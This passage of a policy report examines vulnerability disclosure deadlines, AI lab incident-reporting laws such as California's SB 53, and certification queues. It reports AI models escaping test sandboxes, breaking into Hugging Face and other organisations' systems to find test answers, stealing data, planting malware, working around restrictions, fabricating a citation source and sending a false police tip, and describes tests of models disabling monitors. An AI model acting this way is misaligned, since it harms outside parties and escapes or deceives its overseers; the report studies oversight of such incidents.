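The study measures what happens once a vulnerability is public. A maker that expects publication on day 45 may also hurry beforehand, so the full effect of a deadline could be larger. The study could also overstate the effect, because finders may have published early when they knew that attackers were already active, and makers would have rushed to fix those holes anyway. Later figures are consistent with the study. Project Zero, a Google team that publishes on a fixed schedule, reported in 2022 that makers had taken an average of 52 days to fix its findings in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. These figures have no comparison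 group, and makers may have got better at patching for other reasons.

Publishing a vulnerability pressures the maker because its customers, its competitors and the press learn about the flaw. A confidential report to a government doesn't inform any of them, so the patching study is not evidence for the Chinese duty or the EU's 24-hour early warning. A government may press the maker to act or help it respond, but it may also keep the information for its own hackers. The EU's requirement to warn affected users is closer to publication and should have some of the same effect.

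| Deadline | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who learns of the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker learns that attackers have exploited it | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround | National response teams and ENISA, then affected users |
| China's 2021 rule | The maker learns that it exists | 48 hours | The ministry and the agencies it shares with |
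| Private deadline | The finder reports it to the maker | Usually 30 to 90 days | Everyone |

Publishing a vulnerability also helps attackers, who read the same advisories as customers do. When Project Zero asked the software makers that receive most of its reports about a shorter deadline, they warned that attackers would get details of unpatched vulnerabilities, that staff would fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones from elsewhere, and that a maker facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Project Zero therefore decided to shorten its deadline in steps. It moved to a flat 90 days in November 2026, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

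### What AI labs do with the vulnerabilities their models find

Like the model in the opening example, Anthropic's Claude models have found serious vulnerabilities in image-handling software, including the widely used ImageMagick and OpenEXR. They have also found thousands of others. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The figures below cover the year to 2 November 2026.

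| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that organisations using Anthropic's models under its Project Glasswing programme found at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* reports that OpenAI found 81 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 948 potential ones in the Linux kernel.

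No law required the labs to look for these vulnerabilities, and none specifies what they must do after finding them, so they write their own policies. Anthropic has allowed software makers 90 days before it publishes a vulnerability. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, starting with those reported on 1 January 2027. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the target is seven days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds that a maker that is progressing toward a fix can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

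OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline for disclosing vulnerabilities in other makers' software, and the company normally publishes only with the maker's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in cases such as when attackers are exploiting the vulnerability or the maker does not respond. It may also tell government bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the maker's agreement.

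Its largest case so far involved PHP, a free programming language that runs many of the world's websites. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical vulnerability in PHP. Over the next two months, OpenAI helped coordinate PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare to prepare protections before the details became public, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI then based a five-stage plan for critical vulnerabilities on this experience. The plan brings in governments at the third stage and lets maintainers decide who learns of a vulnerability first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

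Another security company, Wiz, had independently found the same holes in PHP. Anthropic and Project Zero give such rediscovery as their main reason for shorter deadlines. If one model can find a vulnerability, someone else's model probably can too, so keeping it quiet protects users for less time. Google's bug bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Part of that increase must come from people sending more reports overall, so it is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it looks.

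The two companies disagree about whether to delay publishing details after a patch. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days so that users could install the update, but it dropped the delay because attackers can now work out the vulnerability from the patch almost at once. Anthropic still generally holds back full technical details for 30 days. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) supports part of Project Zero's argument. The study tracked attacks on decoy computers and found that patching a previously unknown vulnerability set off a spike in attacks on it.

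### The load on maintainers

The volunteers and companies that maintain this software have to check each report, write a fix and release it. Anthropic knows of patches for about 12% of the vulnerabilities it has reported. The final share will be higher, because many reports are recent and some projects fix vulnerabilities without announcing it.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 4,613 new entries in Anthropic's public ledger between September and November and only 15 newly marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor.

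That is far below the 94% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed as real. The firms count a finding as real even if the maintainer has good reason not to fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports without the firms' review, often because maintainers had asked for every finding. Evidence from one project is not conclusive, but it suggests that maintainers do much of the checking that the headline figures leave out.

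Shorter deadlines add to this pressure. The researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. In November it disclosed that some critical and high-severity reports were still unpublished after its 90-day deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Waiting may have been kinder, but software makers have less reason to hurry when they see deadlines pass without consequence.

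Open-source projects patched faster than commercial makers in the early 2000s, but they received far fewer reports then, so the patching study does not settle how volunteers will respond. A deadline can move a vulnerability to the top of a maintainer's list, but it doesn't give the maintainer more time. Models that write good patches might save maintainers time, and a lab can supply such models without any law.

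### What the lab would owe and what the maker would owe

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker of a product to report its vulnerabilities, so a lab that finds one in someone else's program doesn't have to report it to the EU, just as it wouldn't under the American state laws. If the image library is a volunteer project that earns no money, its maintainers are also outside the Act. But the Act does cover a camera company that builds the library into its products, and if attackers exploit the vulnerability in its cameras, the company has 24 hours to report it.

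| Situation | The lab | The software's maker |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds an unexploited hole in a commercial program | No duty to report; its own policy applies | No EU report; in China, a report within 48 hours |
| Attackers exploit that hole | No duty, unless its own product contains the same code | EU report within 24 hours |
| Attackers exploit a hole in an app that the lab sells in the EU | EU report within 24 hours, because the lab is the maker | Not applicable |

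The last row could cover the email leak. If the lab's assistant is a phone app and criminals use hidden text to steal messages through it, the lab probably has to report. If people can reach the assistant only through a web browser, the Act doesn't count it as a product. From December 2027, a maker that finds a vulnerability in a component of its own product must also tell whoever maintains the component. A lab that ships the image library inside its app would then have to tell the volunteers about any vulnerability it finds in the library.

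The Act is harder to apply to AI agents. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor used it, and it exempts good-faith testing. When an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's system, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident is hard to classify as either malicious exploitation or good-faith testing.

By contrast, a Chinese lab would be unwise, after the Log4j case, to tell a foreign software maker about a serious vulnerability without also telling the ministry. The rule also stops the lab from giving unpublished details to a foreign coordinator, which is what Anthropic does when a maintainer does not reply.

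If lawmakers extended reporting duties to labs that find vulnerabilities, the effect would depend largely on when the deadline started to run. Anthropic has more than 31,000 candidate vulnerabilities that no outside firm has reviewed. If a 48-hour deadline began with a model's first suspicion, the lab would have to report all of them, including the false ones, and the agency would have to protect a large store of unpatched vulnerabilities. Starting the deadline only when a person confirmed a finding would avoid this, but a lab could then delay reporting by leaving findings unreviewed.

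## What AI labs must report, and what they reported in 2026

Under the new state AI laws, as under the software rules in Europe and China, a company's reporting deadline starts when it learns of a reportable event, but the state laws cover far fewer events. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and California concluded that its new law did not require a report.

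### How California's incident duty works

What an incident duty demands of a lab depends on which events count, when the deadline starts, how long it runs, who receives the report and who may read it later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, lists four events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does), changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
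- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Every event on the list except deception must involve actual harm. Lawmakers added this requirement to some categories when they narrowed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

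The exception for tests matters because red teams try to produce this kind of deception on purpose. A team might tell a model that a monitoring program will stop it from finishing its task, leave the program's settings within reach, and see whether the model switches it off and hides the fact. Without the exception, each such result could start a legal deadline, and the lab that ran the most tests would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. If the test was part of the lab's assessment of catastrophic risk, the lab must still summarise the result in its transparency report, but only when it releases the model.

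The exception covers only tests designed to bring out the deception. If a model deceives its monitors while engineers are testing its coding, the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and report it if so. Even without the exception, the developer would not have to report the pathogen flaw from the opening example, because the model neither deceived its developer nor hurt anyone.

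The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The developer can amend its report later, so it does not have to finish investigating before filing. SB 53 does not define discovery, and in a large company an engineer may notice something odd months before a manager understands it.

The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and can be very short. It needs the date of the event, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

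Normally every three months, large developers also send the office confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover how they assess these risks.

The public cannot obtain incident reports under the state's public-records law. The attorney general or the emergency office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, contains no rule against using a report as evidence. A lab must therefore assume that the attorney general, who enforces the law, may read its report and that a plaintiff may request it in pre-trial discovery.

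### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. The models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Most of the intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

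Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion run by an autonomous AI agent into some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack and told law enforcement. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI got its own security alert on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on the company within three days to release more details, and questions from reporters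 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not answer.

In late July, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed login details to get into a small number of accounts on other services. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour independently. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

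The August account, summarised in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how hard it can be to say when a company discovered a problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were, and the hacking tests resumed. If a 15-day reporting duty had covered these events, the report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the break-in, counting from the first observation. It would have been due on 4 August counting from the day OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in.

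OpenAI's first public statement came well before the later deadline and contained more than California requires in an incident report, so a legal duty would have added little to it. A duty might have helped in the spring, if it had pushed the team that saw the first signs to tell someone senior.

### Why California did not expect a report

In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, so deception is the only event on the list that could still apply.

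KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also points to the exception for tests, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But under the law's wording, the exception may not have applied, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to draw out deception of OpenAI itself. Even without the exception, the state would have had to show that the models used "deceptive techniques" against the company and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The models got around controls meant to isolate them, but whether they did so by deception is open to argument.

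The injury threshold, more than the exception, is therefore probably why OpenAI did not have to report the case to the state. Both protect testing by letting a lab provoke almost any behaviour in its own models without starting a reporting deadline. But they make no provision for an outside company that never agreed to take part in the test. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell Hugging Face what had happened either.

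Other laws fill only some of the gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone if no such rule applies. The White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models did not include public incident reports either, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

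Whether a wider definition would discourage testing depends on what it added. If labs had to report every attempt by a model to escape from a test, they would have a reason to avoid tests that invite escape. If they had to report only unauthorised access to someone else's systems, they could avoid reports by containing their tests well. But they could also avoid them by not checking for such access, which is the same weakness as in the EU's duty on software makers.

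State officials and OpenAI have both moved towards a wider law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

On 21 August, OpenAI had itself asked for the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

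This does not fit well with the claim that labs fear any duty to examine their own models more closely. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the request. It was already doing the extra monitoring, which it said was expensive and caused delays, and one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might find the same burden harder to absorb. By August the public also knew about OpenAI's worst incident, so a wider law could reveal less about OpenAI than about labs that had stayed quiet.

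### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, more than 141,000 of them according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three cases, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The test environment had been left connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests.

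Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that nobody noticed the incidents when they happened months earlier. In one, the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose it. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that wants licensed outside bodies to check AI labs, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The argument fits Anthropic's three cases well, but it fits the Hugging Face case less well because the victim had caught the attack and published a notice before OpenAI knew about it.

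A badly designed reporting duty could discourage work like Anthropic's review. No law required the company to reread old test records, and rereading them could only produce bad news, but it did so anyway and urged other labs to do the same. It may have thought that someone else would find the incidents eventually, or that admitting them nine days after OpenAI's announcement would do it less harm than admitting them alone. If each finding had required a report and risked a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to advise against the search.

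After the search, Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also examined records of other recent tests and found several more badly configured test environments that models had exploited, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

On 9 October Anthropic published another set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and the company's own use of its models, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

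In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". California's law would not have helped the police, because the tip hurt nobody and because reports under the law go to the state rather than to whoever the model affected.

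The suspension is the clearest example from 2026 of a lab cutting back a kind of testing after finding a flaw. A test without live internet access shows less about how an agent will behave on real websites, where a flaw like the email leak would appear. But no reporting duty caused the suspension. The tests were affecting strangers, and a lab with no legal duties might have made the same choice. OpenAI likewise tightened its research systems in July and accepted that this would slow its research.

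| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July 2026 | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI linked it to its own models |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Months before the disclosure | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed old test records |
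| OpenAI agents take over an unused German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September | Reuters reported it; OpenAI officials already knew |
| Six smaller cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | 16 September | OpenAI published them under a new policy |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | October | Anthropic reviewed its models' actions |

### What OpenAI told the public, and the lawsuit that followed

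The wiki case shows that a lab may stay silent when it has no duty to disclose. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company had also acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders published them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

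On 16 September OpenAI adopted its own disclosure policy, which goes much further than SB 53. The policy covers incidents in development and testing as well as in products on sale, even if they harmed no one and are not part of a pattern, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for staff to report problems. Senior safety staff decide which ones to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

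The six cases published that day were mostly small. In one, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI warned that the reports describe single instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it at any time. Still, OpenAI published these small failures when no law required it to, so it did not treat silence as always safer.

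Two months later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint draws on the company's public disclosures. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state accuses OpenAI of poor security, misleading the public, obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

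California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The state also alleges a public nuisance. Fifteen other states had demanded more information from the company after the intrusion, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

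Critics of disclosure duties can point to this lawsuit as their best evidence so far from an AI lab. OpenAI told the public and the state about its failures, and the state cited them in its complaint. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count how often the lab's agents escape, or not to share the number.

Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have relied on keeping that attack secret. In its lawsuit, the state mainly objects to how OpenAI ran the tests and to what it allegedly held back, and a lab that had disclosed less would have been more open to the second complaint. The state sued under ordinary consumer law, which would apply even if California repealed SB 53. It thought that SB 53 required no report, but the definition that exempts a test from reporting does not prevent the state from suing over it.

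### Whether labs became less open after the rules began

Several groups score how much AI companies publish, and their results conflict. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition.

This apparent sharp retreat began before the California law took effect, when the EU's duties had been in force for only four months. The index's questions had also changed, with new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it now included companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Many of the questions concern training data, computing power and use after release, so a company could lose points without publishing any less about its red-teaming.

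By contrast, grades rose in the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. These grades cover safety practices as a whole, so they can rise even if a company reveals less. According to KQED, the 2026 edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger limits.

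Labs published system cards less consistently in 2025, before any American law required them. TechCrunch reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, Google's delay would now risk a penalty, but OpenAI's choice might not if GPT-4.1 fell below the law's computing threshold.

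SB 53 sets only a minimum, so a company can comply with a shorter card than it used to publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Researchers could count the redactions in each year's cards, though nobody appears to have published such a count yet. A count would also miss anything the writers left out of the first draft.

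Safety frameworks offer a more direct test, since they should have become vaguer in 2026 if liability for breaking them makes vague promises safer for labs. One change at OpenAI fits this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a new Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework.

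Separating the two documents could limit a regulator to enforcing the more modest one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is loosely worded in places. It describes a risk assessment process that "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which would be hard to break. It also makes firmer commitments, including one to model systemic risks to guide OpenAI's evaluations before a model goes on sale.

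Despite the separation, OpenAI still has some legal responsibility for what the older document says, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. A company writing one document for both California and the EU also has an innocent reason to keep its legal duties separate from its internal rules.

Competition could also explain the looser promises. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A company under that pressure would want flexibility whether or not a state could fine it. Some agents can also now break into other companies' systems, causing incidents that 2024 models could not, so a lab may disclose more cases in 2026 but a smaller share of those it knows about.

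The record does not show that the rules made labs less open. Some promises weakened while the number of published failures rose, and both changes have causes other than the law. A better test would use the same list of questions to compare a lab's cards for similar models before and after January 2026, and check whether the details most useful to a plaintiff disappeared first.

### The fines and the first official count

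A developer that hides a reportable incident in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes. If the state had treated all of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control as separate violations and won the maximum for each, the $80 million total would equal about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue.

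A fine this small gives a lab little reason to be candid. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a lab $5 million in lost business and legal fees, and the state would discover one hidden incident in five. Hiding the incident would avoid that $5 million loss at an expected fine of $200,000. The lab would need some other reason to report, such as the risk that an employee goes to the attorney general, the victim publishes first, or a jury later hears about the concealment.

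The Unfair Competition Law is a larger worry for a lab deciding whether to test. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. Counted that way, the penalties for misleading 400 customers could reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

California's first incident summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken security. It may list no incidents, since the state did not think the Hugging Face intrusion qualified, even though models from two labs had broken into the systems of at least four outside organisations.

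## How pre-release certification and audits affect testing time

A lab that meets the state laws' disclosure duties can release a model whenever it likes, but pre-release certification would make it wait for approval. Most objections to certification concern the time it takes. Models may wait in a queue, and a repaired model may need approval again. Required tests may also take staff time away from red-teaming. Another objection is that testers may face pressure to find fewer problems if their findings can stop a launch.

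### Waiting for a reviewer

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of how long a model would spend with a regulator:

average time in review = 1 ÷ (reviews completed per month − models arriving per month)

The formula includes both the wait and the review itself. It assumes that models arrive at random, that review times vary at random, and that one team reviews the models in order of arrival. Suppose the team can complete two reviews a month.

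| Models arriving per month | Share of time the team is busy | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 month |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 months |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 months |

The team has spare capacity in every row, but it cannot use idle time in a quiet week to do reviews that arrive in a busy one. Going from 1.5 to 1.8 arrivals a month adds only one model every three months or so, but it lengthens the average time by three months. Adding staff can shorten it by a similar amount. With 1.8 arrivals a month, a team that could complete 2.5 reviews a month instead of two would cut the average from five months to about 1.4. If arrivals reached two a month, the original team's queue would keep growing.

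Real reviews would not fit these assumptions perfectly. If every review took exactly half a month, the five-month average would fall to about 2.8 months. If labs rushed to submit models in response to a rival's launch, the bunched submissions would lengthen the wait.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models above the laws' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That is nearly five new models a month, not counting updates. A regulator would need to complete nearly six reviews a month to keep the average review time at one month.

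The US government already requires federal agencies to use encryption products validated under a standard called FIPS 140. An approved private laboratory tests each product, and staff of a programme at NIST, the US standards agency, review the laboratory's report. By February 2024 the queue for validation was so long that the programme offered provisional validation to products submitted before that year, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Only 19 products had completed validation under the newest version of the standard since 2022.

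The provisional certificates did little to shorten the wait, according to a conference presentation by Lawlor (2025). In late September 2025 the programme had about 15 people and 236 modules in process, and it had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The programme was aiming to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

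Two modules that were already on NIST's *Modules In Process List* in mid-2025 spent most of their time there waiting. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records, an Intel module waited for a reviewer for at least 250 of its 341 days on the list. An Amazon module waited for at least 329 of 377 days, and its review took 25. Two cases cannot show the typical wait, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, credits the programme with a continued effort to cut the backlog. Some delays are also on the applicant's side, since NIST's list explains that a module may be waiting for its laboratory or its maker to act.

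A lab's red team could keep attacking a model while it waited for certification, so a long queue would not necessarily reduce testing. But a lab expecting a five-month wait would have a reason to apply before finishing its own tests, to hold its place. A careful lab that tested first would join the queue behind it. Regulators could discourage early applications by sending incomplete ones to the back of the queue.

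### Approving a product again after each fix

If a red team finds a flaw during the wait for certification or after release, and the lab repairs the model, the certificate may no longer cover the repaired version.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that when a company patches a validated encryption module, the old version keeps its validation but the patched version has none, because validation covers only what a laboratory tested. Federal agencies must use validated modules and must also patch known vulnerabilities, and sometimes no product lets them do both.

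FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, generally tells providers to apply a patch even if the patched version has not been validated. It argues that the risk from a known vulnerability can outweigh the assurance of a certificate. Providers must document any unvalidated module they use. If they follow the updates of a validated module, they must show that each major new version was submitted for validation within six months of release. NIST similarly advises agencies to patch first, and recommends that the maker then seek expedited validation.

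The programme has also made patching cheaper. Under the previous version of the standard, NIST waived its fee and fast-tracked patches that fixed publicly listed vulnerabilities, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the maker had to apply as if the product were new. The waiver and fast track show that officials took the problem seriously, but no figures appear to exist on how many organisations left a vulnerability open to keep a certificate.

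Many medical devices also need approval before sale, but FDA, the US regulator, does not require makers to repeat it for most security patches. Its fact sheet tells manufacturers that they can always update a device for cybersecurity and that the agency "does not typically need to review changes" made solely for that purpose. The manufacturer has to check that the change works. According to Healthcare Packaging, updates that could harm patients' health do not count as routine, and it is a myth that healthcare organisations cannot patch a device for security reasons. Mistakenly believing that a patch needs new approval could still delay a repair.

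The FDA also asks about patches before a device is sold. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* refers manufacturers to guidance on the patch and update plans to include in their premarket submissions. The agency can therefore review how a manufacturer will handle patches without reviewing every patch.

An AI regulator could use the same approach for some fixes. If a lab dealt with the pathogen flaw from the opening example by adding a filter, the model would not change, and the regulator could check the filter later. Retraining is harder to exempt because it adjusts numbers throughout the model, so a 30% rule would make little sense, and it can change behaviour unrelated to the flaw. A newer model can also be less safe than the one it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but did worse in two areas of safety, according to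 Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

Companies and outsiders may also disagree about when an update becomes a new model. Gallagher describes one such case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode and at first pointed to safety evaluations of the older model. It later said it had run additional ones. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think release, the group suspected that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

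Requiring labs to certify fixes before releasing them would discourage red-teaming after release. If the wait for certification were five months, a lab that found a flaw would have to leave it open for that long, withdraw the model, or break the law by repairing it, so it might prefer not to look for flaws. Letting labs release fixes immediately and have them checked later would remove most of that deterrent, though some retrained models would reach users before anyone outside the lab had examined them.

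### Required tests and open-ended red-teaming

Nobody appears to have published how AI evaluators divide their hours between required tests and open-ended red-teaming. The closest evidence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which Holden Karnofsky gives his own views on Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. He led the rewrite of that framework and published his account in February, the same day Anthropic (2026) released the third version.

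Karnofsky wrote that safety-minded staff often do much of the work a safety policy creates, and that compliance can keep them from more important tasks. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He worried that Anthropic's old policy had focused on stopping thieves from copying its models and so led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements.

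But Karnofsky also credited the policy with protections he thinks Anthropic would not otherwise have built. It made the company a good deal better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation between many busy teams. Writing a public report on these protections also forced staff to gather information from across the company and showed them their biggest weaknesses, so the paperwork helped with testing. He was not sure the result justified the effort.

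Suppose a lab has 20 evaluators and six weeks between the end of training and the launch, which gives it 120 person-weeks for red-teaming. If certification took 40 of them, 80 would remain. If the launch then waited four weeks for the regulator and the evaluators kept testing the model, they would gain another 80, for a total of 160. If managers moved them to the next model during the wait, the lab would do a third less red-teaming than it would have without certification.

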